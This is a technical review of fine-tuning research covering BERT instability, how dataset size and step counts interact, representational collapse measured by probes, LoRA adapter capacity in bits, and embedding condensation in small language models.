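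Even with corrected Adam, three epochs were too few when Zhang and colleagues tuned BERT on 1,000-example samples. Three epochs at their batch size of 32 gave only 96 steps, so they tried runs of 200 to 3,200 steps and chose the best length on validation data. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 52.2% to 67.5%, and scores on six other datasets rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Resetting some of BERT's top layers to random values before tuning raised MNLI accuracy to 66.4% with no extra steps. The same 1,000 examples could therefore produce a much better model than the standard recipe did.

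Mosbach and colleagues combined the two remedies, using corrected Adam for 20 epochs. Mean accuracy on the full RTE dataset rose from 50.9% to 67.3%, compared with 65.3% for Mixout. On CoLA, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 25.6 to 1.8. Runs that fitted the training data equally well still varied somewhat, which the team attributes to differences in generalisation. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) used corrected Adam and five epochs as its default.

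Adam's bias correction is not itself essential. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, pretrained a 160-million-parameter language model and found that, with a warm-up and a decaying learning rate, the best result was the same with or without the correction. With a constant learning rate, omitting it worsened results at the usual β values, but including it worsened them slightly when both β values were 0.95. They interpret the correction as a hidden learning-rate schedule. On this view, BERT's early updates were too large, and a long enough explicit warm-up could also have prevented the problem.

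### How dataset size sets the length of training

The number of steps in a run is

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

The BERT recipe also raises the learning rate from zero over the first 10% of steps, so the length of the warm-up depends on dataset size too. The effect on uncorrected Adam is large:

| Three epochs at batch size 16 | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 188 | 18,750 |
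| Warm-up steps | 19 | 1,875 |
| Update size relative to corrected Adam, end of warm-up | 6.3 | 1.09 |
| Update size relative to corrected Adam, last step | 2.4 | 1.00 |

Both runs have the same nominal learning rate, but the peak effective rate is almost six times higher in the short run. Changing only the number of examples therefore also changes how long the model trains and how large its early updates are.

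Fixing the number of steps removes this difference but changes how many times the model trains on each example. In 18,750 steps, it goes through a set of 1,000 examples 300 times but a set of 100,000 only three times. At a given batch size, steps and epochs cannot both stay constant as the dataset grows, so an experiment on data size should fix the steps and report the number of epochs.

Both BERT studies used full fine-tuning and measured accuracy and stability, but not the effective rank of the hidden states or the cosines between concept directions. They therefore do not show whether matching the number of training steps would also have restored the geometry. The extra steps might even have made it worse, because 314 passes over 1,000 examples could restore a model's accuracy while causing neural collapse. The studies also provide little evidence about small adapters, or about smaller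 models such as BERT-base, in which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability.

### Tests on newer models

The closest recent test found that extra steps helped much less. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tuned Laya, a classifier built on the newer encoder ModernBERT-large, on parts of a 2,818-example dataset. At four epochs, 143 examples gave 12 steps and the full set gave 160. They then retrained on the smaller samples for about 160 steps:

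| Examples | Accuracy, 4 epochs | Accuracy, about 160 steps | Share of gap to full data closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3% | 76.2% | 15% |
| 564 | 78.7% | 80.6% | 23% |

Neither gain was statistically significant, and each rests on a single seed. A second seed trained on 564 examples for four epochs reached 80.9%, slightly more than the longer training run. Longer training also made the model's predicted probabilities much less reliable. On SciTail, by contrast, matching the number of training steps had closed 70% of the gap in mean accuracy. The results probably differ because Laya already scored 69.4% before tuning, so there were few outright failures for longer training to fix. Once a model trains reliably, most of the remaining gap may well come from the data.

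Large language models give conflicting results. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that tripling the number of fresh examples lowered validation loss in every test on three Qwen3 models. These runs lasted one epoch, so at a given batch size, tripling the data also tripled the number of steps. Their study of repeated passes is more informative, and it showed that extra steps on old examples were a poor substitute for new ones. After about two epochs, validation loss rose, judged output quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions.

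Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite when they trained models on long worked solutions with the number of updates fixed at 51,200. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on mathematics and science benchmarks after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. Validation loss rose with repetition here too, but accuracy improved. Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers, since models completed 24% of them after one pass and about 89% after 32. The advantage had limits, as Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% with eight passes and fell to 12.4% with 128.

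Dataset size can affect optimisation even when the number of steps is the same. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on synthetic tasks and found that they often learned in fewer steps from a smaller, repeated dataset. In one task, a network needed about 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit did not come from what the network learned about the task. They attribute the speed-up to faster growth of some layers' weights, and could remove the gap by adjusting the initial weights or learning rates of individual layers. Differences in optimisation can therefore still favour one dataset size in a comparison at equal steps, unless the experimenter tunes the learning rate separately for each size.

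## Probes for other tasks: RoBERTa in 2020 and chains of tuning in 2026

The BERT studies measured how well a model learned its new task. A model can do well on that measure and still lose information that other tasks need. Aghajanyan and colleagues defined representational collapse as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". By "generalizable" they meant useful across many tasks, so a score on the new task can't reveal the collapse.

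### What RoBERTa kept after learning sentiment

Aghajanyan and colleagues used linear probes to test whether representations were still useful, because distance from the original model does not show this. They also considered estimating the mutual information between representations and tasks, but such estimates are unreliable in high dimensions.

They first tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then froze the model and trained a new linear layer, or probe, on top of it for each of six other tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English sentence tasks. They did this with four tuning methods: standard fine-tuning, an earlier method called SMART, and their own R3F and R4F. On every task, the best probe came from R3F or R4F and the worst from standard fine-tuning. They plotted the scores but didn't list the values.

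In a second experiment, they tuned one model on SST-2, QNLI, QQP (detecting duplicate questions) and RTE, in that order, and probed for sentiment after each stage. The sentiment probe got worse along the chain with standard fine-tuning, but changed much less with their methods. In a third experiment, they repeated the four-task sequence three times, and R4F again kept more than standard fine-tuning.

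The chain is better evidence of collapse than the first experiment, which compared tuning methods only with each other. Aghajanyan and colleagues do not describe probing RoBERTa before tuning, so standard fine-tuning may have left its representations as useful as before while R3F improved them. In the chain, each stage can be compared with the one before, so a falling score is a real loss. But the model had been trained directly on sentiment, so this loss is close to ordinary forgetting.

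Scarce data did not cause the poor probe results in the first experiment. SST-2 has about 67,000 examples, and the listed 20,935 steps at a batch size of 32 make ten passes through them. Too few steps and uncorrected Adam are also unlikely causes in the cyclic test, because its baseline already included the longer training and bias correction that Zhang and colleagues recommended. Aghajanyan and colleagues blamed standard gradient descent, but they did not vary the dataset size, so their results don't show whether fewer examples would have made the collapse worse.

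### R3F and its indirect link to collapse

R3F adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

loss = task loss + λ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

Here p is the model's predicted probability distribution for a text, and q is its prediction after random noise is added to the text's input vectors. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.8, 0.2), the expression in brackets equals 0.081. The noise has a scale of only 0.00001, and λ ranged from 0.1 to 5 in the GLUE experiments. R4F also rescales the output layer's weights so that the layer cannot magnify differences between representations.

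SMART searches for the noise that changes the prediction most, which takes extra forward and backward passes. R3F draws the noise at random and needs only one extra forward pass.

The R3F penalty does not use the original model. Aghajanyan and colleagues derived it from trust-region methods, which limit how far each training step can move the model, but after several approximations it only favors smooth predictions on the new task's texts. Better probe results after R3F would therefore show that smoothness helps, but not that ordinary gradient descent causes the collapse.

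### REPINA and a failed replication

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, did compare the tuned model with the original. Their method, REPINA, adds the penalty

min over φ of Σ ‖f₀(x) − φ(f(x))‖²

where f₀(x) is the original representation of a text, f(x) is the tuned one, and φ is a function that tries to recover the original from the tuned version. A shift, rotation or rescaling costs nothing if φ can undo it.

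Suppose four texts have the original representations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Moving all of them by (5, 5) gives a total squared distance of 200, although no information is lost. Setting every second coordinate to zero gives a distance of only 2, even though it makes texts that differed only in that coordinate identical. With a linear φ, the penalty is 0 for the shift and 1 for the lost coordinate, so the change that loses information correctly gets the larger penalty.

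Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested two versions. REPINA-I allows no correction at all, so it simply holds the representations near their old values. REPINA-MLP lets φ be a small two-layer network. They tuned BERT-large on one of eight tasks, with at most 10,000 examples each, then froze it and trained linear layers for twelve other tasks. They also measured the spread of the representations by the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of their dot-product matrix:

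| Method | Mean probe score | Spread over ten axes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 39.4 | 92 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 93 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 43.2 | 118 |
| Top layers reset before tuning | 44.0 | 91 |
| REPINA-MLP | 47.1 | 91 |
| REPINA-I | 48.1 | 135 |

R3F beat standard fine-tuning on every probe in 2020 but was slightly worse here. The base model was different, the datasets were smaller, and memory limits forced batch sizes of one to four, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

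The low score for standard fine-tuning may partly reflect failed training. After standard tuning on RTE, all twelve probes did no better than a constant guess, and the hidden states lay almost exactly along one line. The probes after tuning on MNLI did just as badly. Razdaibiedina and colleagues left failed runs out of their main accuracy results, but they don't mention doing so when they describe the probes. Standard fine-tuning averaged 51.4% on RTE itself with failed runs included and 70.8% without them. Dropping RTE and MNLI from the probe averages cuts REPINA-I's lead over standard fine-tuning from 8.7 points to 5.9, but the smaller lead is less likely to come from models that never learned anything.

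Razdaibiedina and colleagues did vary the amount of data, but only when measuring performance on the tuned task:

| Training examples | REPINA-I's lead, all runs | REPINA-I's lead, failed runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 2.3 |

Most of the benefit on small datasets came from avoiding failed runs. The twelve probes were not repeated at these sizes, so the experiment does not show whether the representations lose more of their general information as the data shrink.

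### Four rounds of tuning on one model

Liu and colleagues measured both geometry and usefulness in their 2026 study of sequential post-training. They tuned models in successive stages on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety (mostly refusing harmful requests). The adapters had rank 16 and α = 32, and covered the attention and feed-forward matrices.

After every stage, they ran the same 12,000 texts through the model, so changes in the measurements could not come from changes in the text. Each text was a prompt with a fixed response, and the set was balanced across six subject areas. They also gave each checkpoint the same small amount of training on a task that had not appeared in the chain. The score on this task measures how well the model can still learn.

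For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they reported:

| Stage | Score on the stage's own task | Effective rank, as a fraction of width | Mean cosine | Score on a later task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 54.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |
| General refresh | not given | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65.2 |

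The later-task score fell by 10.3 points over the four stages, while the effective rank fell by 22%. A rank of 0.58 in a model 1,536 dimensions wide still means that about 890 dimensions are in use. This is a much milder change than the one in BERT, whose hidden states collapsed onto a single line after fine-tuning on RTE.

The rising scores in the second column are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe the rise as monotonic, but the score dips at the code stage. More importantly, the task changes from row to row, so a mathematics score of 67.5 and a safety score of 70.1 do not show that the model improved at any one task.

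Across the first five rows, effective rank and the later-task score have a correlation of 0.993. But the number of completed stages correlates with the later-task score at −0.985, so these rows can't separate the effect of lost dimensions from the effect of more training. The refresh stage, a short return to general instructions, helps separate the two effects a little, because it added training and yet both the rank and the later-task score went up. General instruction data could have helped the model with the later task directly, though, regardless of its effect on the rank.

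Liu and colleagues also measured how much the adapters from different stages shared output directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rose from 0.24 after the first stage to 0.51 after the last. What the 0.24 refers to is unclear, since the first stage had no earlier adapter to overlap with.

### Controls described, and results reported

Liu and colleagues anticipated most of the alternative explanations and described a control for each. For most of them, they printed what a result would mean but not the result:

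| Alternative explanation | Control described | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| More training, whatever the data | Matched steps and matched dataset size | No values |
| Too low an adapter rank | Several ranks and values of α | A plot, without printed values |
| Something specific to adapters | Full fine-tuning of a 1B model | None |
| The order of the stages | Mathematics before code, and the reverse | A plot, without printed values |
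| Random variation | Three seeds | Mean later-task scores and a plot, but no printed intervals |
| A fault in the measurements | Adapters that do nothing, and probes with shuffled labels | None |
| Current performance or total training explains the link | Regression on later-task score | No coefficients |

The study's missing results on dataset size, rank and full fine-tuning matter most here. If the effective rank had fallen just as far with full fine-tuning, the adapter's low rank could not have been the cause. If it had fallen further with fewer examples and the same number of steps, scarcity would have been a likely cause.

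Liu and colleagues found that collapse grew with the number of training tokens in a stage. If data scarcity caused collapse, extra tokens of new text should have reduced it. But more tokens also mean more steps at a fixed batch size, so the result could equally reflect longer training.

The kind of data also seems to matter. In all five models for which Liu and colleagues gave averages over three seeds, later-task scores were lowest for safety data, 7.8 to 9.3 points below those for general instructions. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so a lack of variety could explain this. But Liu and colleagues did not report how varied their datasets were, and the safety data also differed from the rest in what they taught.

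They acknowledge that a correlation between collapse and later learning does not establish a cause. They say the strongest evidence would come from reducing the collapse while holding the target score, number of tokens and adapter capacity fixed.

### Why later learning is the better test of harm

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that losing dimensions makes later tasks harder to learn. In their simplified model, if a later task depends on a direction v along which the hidden states have variance σᵥ², the number of examples needed to learn the task grows as 1/σᵥ², so halving the variance doubles the number needed.

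The same formula shows how the dimension count can fall without this kind of harm. In the earlier example with 100 equal axes, adding variance along one of them cut the participation ratio from 100 to 8.3. The other 99 axes kept their variance, so a task that depended on one of those would need no more examples than before, though training might be slower because an axis with very large variance limits the learning rate.

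Experiments confirm that representations can become more useful without using more dimensions. REPINA-MLP's probes were nearly 8 points better than those of standard fine-tuning, although its hidden states were no more spread out over ten axes. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that effective rank and usefulness can even move in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rank but made models less robust on unfamiliar data, while during a long phase of pretraining the rank fell and performance on other tasks improved. Their fine-tuning result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, who had found that supervised tuning lowered the rank.

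Li and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden states and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-2-7B scored 97.0% with all its directions, 96.6% without the ten highest-variance ones, and 15.5% with only those ten. The participation ratio depends mostly on the highest-variance directions, which the model barely needed for this task.

Other internal measures have the same weakness. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, they trained a throwaway copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The average size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units and the spread of attention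 did not consistently track this slowdown. In the 53-million-parameter model, for example, the weights grew over the first seven cycles while it got better at learning Vietnamese.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not track effective rank, and the decline they studied is slow. They extrapolate that it would appear in a billion-parameter model after about 1.8 trillion tokens, so it does not plausibly explain damage from a few thousand examples. Their method is still useful for short runs because it tests the ability in question directly. It can also find information that a linear probe misses, since the whole network can adapt.

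How well a model learns a later task also depends on how closely the last training stage resembles that task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that models learned Vietnamese better just after English than after other languages, and worse just after Japanese. These differences often hid the loss of learning ability, so when the researchers probed more often, they probed only after languages that helped with Vietnamese to a similar degree. The later-task scores of Liu and colleagues may be confounded in the same way. Safety data may prepare a model less well for the later task than general instructions do, which would explain both the low score after the safety stage and the recovery after the refresh.

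To find the cause of a decline in later learning, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and test again. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, did this for the readout, the final matrix that turns hidden states into a score for every possible next token. During training, the error signal g at the output must pass back through the readout w to reach the rest of the network. They measured how much of it gets through as

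R = average of ‖wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

After the model was trained on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed, R had fallen for mathematics, coding and general question answering, and the model learned all three more slowly. Neither change appeared for PubMed itself. When Ren and colleagues restored the original readout before training on the new tasks, the models recovered part of their ability to learn. Across models, tasks and checkpoints, the fall in R had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benefit of restoring the readout.

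This cause cannot account for the decline in Qwen2.5-1.5B if the adapters covered only the attention and feed-forward matrices, because the readout then stayed frozen. The nearest equivalent in the study by Liu and colleagues is a penalty on the mean squared cosine between centred hidden states. The penalty rises as the participation ratio falls, so it acts directly on the suspected cause, lost variety. If the penalty improved later learning at the same target score, with the same data and adapter rank, lost variety would be a likely cause of the harm. Liu and colleagues plotted the penalty's effects but did not print the scores needed for that comparison.

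## Limits set by adapter rank and base model size

Liu, Chen and colleagues did not publish the results of their rank comparison, so their study can't show whether a rank-16 adapter was too small for its data. Other researchers have trained adapters on increasing amounts of data until the adapters ran out of capacity. Their experiments show what happens at that limit and roughly how much data it takes to reach it.

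### Where low ranks fall behind

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines (2025) compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512. They tried several learning rates for each rank so that they would not mistake the effect of a badly chosen rate for a lack of capacity. They measured loss directly instead of using benchmark scores, which are noisier.

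At their best learning rates, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed almost the same learning curve. Low-rank adapters followed it for a while and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. After that, their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

If the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning stays the same at every rank, something other than rank is causing it. Schulman found such a gap at large batch sizes, which hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning even when the rank was raised. This is probably because the product BA is harder to train than W itself. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem is usually avoidable.

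Early in training, rank makes almost no difference. The update (α/r)BA is α times the average of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. Every piece starts from the same random distribution and has the same expected first update, so the expected average does not depend on r. The curves for different ranks were so close at first that the team worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank. Ranks 16 and 256 should therefore perform almost identically when a model is tuned on 50 examples for a few dozen steps. That similarity would not show that rank 16 is enough for a longer run on more data.

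Reusing a learning rate from full fine-tuning can also make an adapter look too small. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Schulman suggests a factor of 15 for runs under about 100 steps, based on anecdotal evidence. Changes to A have little effect until B has grown from zero, and this slow phase takes up much of a short run.

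The choice of layers matters more than these small differences in rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices (about 250 million parameters) did clearly worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) matrices (about 240 million). Adding attention matrices to a feed-forward adapter brought no further gain. Attention-only adapters also learned more slowly on small datasets. Schulman tentatively suggests that the layers with the most parameters, which in these models are the feed-forward layers, have the most influence on early training. For someone with 50 examples and an attention-only adapter, adding the feed-forward layers is therefore a better first test than raising the rank.

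### Measuring an adapter's capacity in bits

To find out how much an adapter can store, Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, trained adapters on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. If the tuned model gives a sequence the probability p, then

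memorised bits = max(0, 704 + log₂ p)

A sequence with p = 2⁻²⁰⁰, for example, counts as 504 memorised bits. For a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found:

| Random sequences | Bits in the data | Share stored | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 563,200 | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 1,126,400 | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 2,252,800 | 54% | 2.22 |
| 6,400 | 4,505,600 | 0% | 0.00 |

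The adapter stored nearly everything until the data exceeded about two bits per parameter. The zero in the last row is partly an artefact of the measure. Before tuning, the model's predictions fit ordinary text, and it needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence. The adapter therefore had to remove an excess of 364 bits before any memorisation counted, and it did not do so with its training spread over 6,400 sequences.

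Training length affects these measurements too. Tan and colleagues trained adapters on a small model with 2.2 million parameters for up to 256,000 steps. Measurements at 16,000 steps were 14–34% too low, so a short run can make an adapter's capacity look smaller than it is. After the longest runs, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. The rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits from a dataset of 1.4 million bits and only 653,000 bits from one of 5.8 million bits, which is strong evidence of a real limit on its capacity.

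At equal size, feed-forward adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter and attention adapters stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53, a wider gap. Part of that gap may come from optimisation, because the attention adapter stored nothing when the learning rate was three times higher.

### How much information the training data contain

In reinforcement learning, a reward that only marks an answer as right or wrong supplies at most about one bit per attempt. Schulman trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. As expected from this estimate, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

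Text contains more information. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) measures the size of a dataset by the number of bits the base model needs to encode it:

bits = −Σ log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

The fall in this total during training is the amount the adapter has stored. In Engram's example, a rank-6 adapter on one feed-forward block stored 6.67 kilobytes of a 6.75-kilobyte dataset, or 98.8%, after 3,981 training steps. To find the capacity of other adapters, the company trains them on synthetic datasets with a known number of bits. It reports that the results predict the rank that real datasets need. Engram's business is training customised models, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

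The same calculation works for the incident reports, which contain 10,000 tokens (50 reports of 200 tokens each). Suppose the base model's loss on them is 2.08 nats per token, the unit most training software uses. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 3 bits per token. The dataset then holds 30,000 bits, or 3.75 kilobytes, which is just over half of what the rank-6 adapter stored in a single block. If tuning lowers the loss to 0.5 bits per token, the adapter has stored 25,000 bits.

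Engram found that LoRA stores less per parameter as the rank rises, whereas Tan and colleagues found that it stores more, at least between ranks 1 and 16. The two studies used different models and data, and it isn't clear which difference matters. For a dataset as small as 30,000 bits, the disagreement has no practical effect.

### Can 50 or 500 examples fill a rank-16 adapter?

Adapter rank is almost certainly not the limiting factor if the adapter covers all the layers. A rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it can store 80 million bits (10 megabytes), which is enough for about 27 million tokens of the reports at three bits per token. Three bits is a cautious estimate, since Schulman puts the usual loss at about one bit per token.

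| Adapter | Approximate capacity | Share filled by 50 reports | Share filled by 500 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, all layers | 80 million bits | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Rank 16, attention only, at 0.53 bits per parameter | 8 million bits | 0.4% | 4% |
| Rank 16, one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 262,000 bits | 11% | 114% |

Only the adapter on a single matrix could plausibly run out of capacity, and only with 500 reports. If the model trains on the labels alone, even that adapter has enough capacity, because 500 yes-or-no labels contain at most 500 bits of information.

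Experiments on ordinary text support the estimate. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to write up clinical notes. With 1,000 examples, full fine-tuning and adapters of ranks 1 to 64 all reached about the same training loss, and rank 1 had the second lowest. Baseten attributed the differences to random variation. With up to 30,000 examples, only ranks 1 and 4 did clearly worse.

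A task may also require much less information than its training text contains. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that a few bits in a single example can often be enough to reach much of a model's best performance if the model already has the capability, but teaching it a new capability takes more information.

In continued pretraining, the data exceed the adapter's capacity. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on about 20 billion tokens of unstructured text. At one bit per token, that text would contain 250 times as much information as the 80-million-bit adapter can store. Schulman notes general agreement that LoRA underperforms full fine-tuning on datasets of this kind.

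An adapter with ample capacity can still fail to learn a small dataset if training repeats each example too few times. Tan and colleagues hid 36 random eight-digit codes in the training data of a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters. Together the codes contained about 950 bits, and the adapter could probably have stored more than 4 million. After three passes of supervised training, it had stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a code that appeared once in the data, compared with 18.9 bits for a code that appeared four times and 23.8 for one that appeared 16 times. More repetition fixed the problem without any change in rank, much as extra training steps did for BERT.

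A task could need changes in more than 16 directions even if its data would fit in a few kilobytes, so an adapter could have enough capacity in bits and still have too low a rank. Rank-1 adapters memorised more than a million bits despite the limit on directions, but memorising examples is easier than learning a rule that works on new ones.

These studies make it very unlikely that a full rank-16 adapter collapses because 50 examples use up its capacity. However, they measured loss and stored information, not the geometry of hidden states, so they don't show what such an adapter does to the hidden states.

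### What a weak base model can still learn

A close fit to the training data says little about the quality of the base model. Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 adapter to a pretrained model and to a copy with random weights. At first, the random model seemed far worse, storing 0.71 bits per parameter against 2.80. But its output layer was the bottleneck. The highest score it could give any token was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 stayed near zero, so no token could receive a probability above

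e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2%

With one added trainable number to scale the scores, the random model stored 3.23 bits per parameter and the pretrained one 2.96. An adapter can therefore memorise 50 reports even when the base model has random weights. Testing on new reports is needed to tell whether the base model has useful features.

Small models may lack those features because of how they were pretrained. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a study of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers mixed two artificial tasks into ordinary text, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models reliably learned the rarest tasks. In small models, training on common material kept overwriting what they had just learned from a rare example. Fine-tuning on a single task largely removes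 this competition, so the study explains why a small base model may lack a feature but doesn't show whether fine-tuning could add it.

### Embedding condensation in small models

The hidden states of some small models look collapsed before any fine-tuning. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, measured the cosine between every pair of tokens in a text, layer by layer. In GPT2, the cosines rose with depth until almost all were close to 1. The researchers call this embedding condensation. Qwen3-0.6B showed a milder version, while GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B showed little of it. This difference between small and large models held within five model families and on four kinds of text.

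Larger models usually have wider hidden states, and random vectors have smaller cosines in higher-dimensional spaces, so hidden-state width alone could produce part of this trend. To rule that out, Liu, Sun and colleagues pretrained four GPT2-like models on a billion tokens each, varying only the width of their feed-forward layers. The larger models still condensed less.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3, through pretraining. Condensation was strongest at the start, when the weights were random, and training gradually reversed it. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, did not reliably reduce condensation. Qwen2.5 models distilled from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 were about as condensed as ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

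The main summary measure is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its mean cosine, which captures how consistently the cosine rises with depth but not how far. Mean cosines of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in successive layers give a correlation of 1, and so do 0.10, 0.50 and 0.99. The average cosine over the last few layers showed the same trend across model sizes, but less clearly. These cosines are also uncentred, so a shared offset could account for much of the effect.

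To reduce condensation, Liu, Sun and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes tokens apart:

dispersion loss = log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / πτ)

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the hidden states of tokens i and j, the sum runs over all pairs of different tokens, and τ is a constant, set to 1. Two tokens that point the same way contribute 1 to the sum, while two at right angles contribute e^−0.5, or 0.61. They trained four existing models on another 200 million tokens, with and without this term, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks:

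| Model | Before | Standard training | With dispersion loss | Next larger model, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 | 37.80 |
| GPT2-medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 | 39.81 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 | 53.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 | 59.14 |

In three of the four models, the dispersion loss closed 21–24% of the gap between the model with standard training and the next larger model. Condensation may therefore explain part of small models' disadvantage, but probably not most of it. GPT2 scored 35.36 when its token embeddings were periodically reset, which was not significantly different from its score with the dispersion loss.

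Using the dispersion loss throughout the pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B raised its average benchmark score from 34.84 to 36.01. Scores rose on six benchmarks and fell on four, and TruthfulQA accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total gain.

The most useful result for small-data tuning is that another 200 million tokens of standard training, without the dispersion loss, barely changed GPT2's condensation. If a tuned GPT2 has cosines near 1, the base model probably had them already, and 500 more reports are unlikely to remove them. Measuring the base model on the same texts would show whether its cosines were near 1 before tuning.

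### When a larger adapter fails

Raising the rank is not a safe default, because a larger adapter can also make training fail. *Structure Over Scale* trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 hard mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
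| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Rank 1 was enough for this task, as the one-bit estimate predicts. Too many trainable parameters alone can't explain the failure at rank 128, because full fine-tuning trains all 8 billion and reached 77.3%.

The learning rate is a more likely cause. *Structure Over Scale* used the same rate, schedule and α for every rank, and acknowledges that tuning them separately could move the point of failure. Schulman tuned the learning rate for each rank and saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. The training set-up in *Structure Over Scale* was also fragile in other ways, since every method, including full fine-tuning, failed with a constant learning rate.

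Larger batches made the failure start at a lower rank. At rank 64, the score fell from 73.1% to 8.7% when the batch size doubled from 64 to 128, and a second seed gave almost the same figures. But each run made only one pass through the data, so doubling the batch size also cut the number of steps from 674 to 337. At 168 steps, even rank 8 scored only 20.3%. Too few steps cannot be the whole explanation, since QuanTA, an adapter with a different structure, still scored 65.8% in 168 steps. Sampling more answers per problem raised the score at rank 256 only from 2.3% to 6.6%.

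A larger adapter can fail after far fewer examples. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang et al., 2026) studied language models that plan a robot's actions and keep training while the robot works. One model proposes actions and another scores them before the robot acts. A third model then evaluates the results, and its evaluations become training data for the first two. With larger adapters, the models gave identical outputs after 10 to 15 examples. Scarce data and excess capacity may both have contributed, since a large adapter can change a model's behaviour quickly and a dozen examples do little to keep its outputs varied. A lower learning rate might also have prevented the failure.

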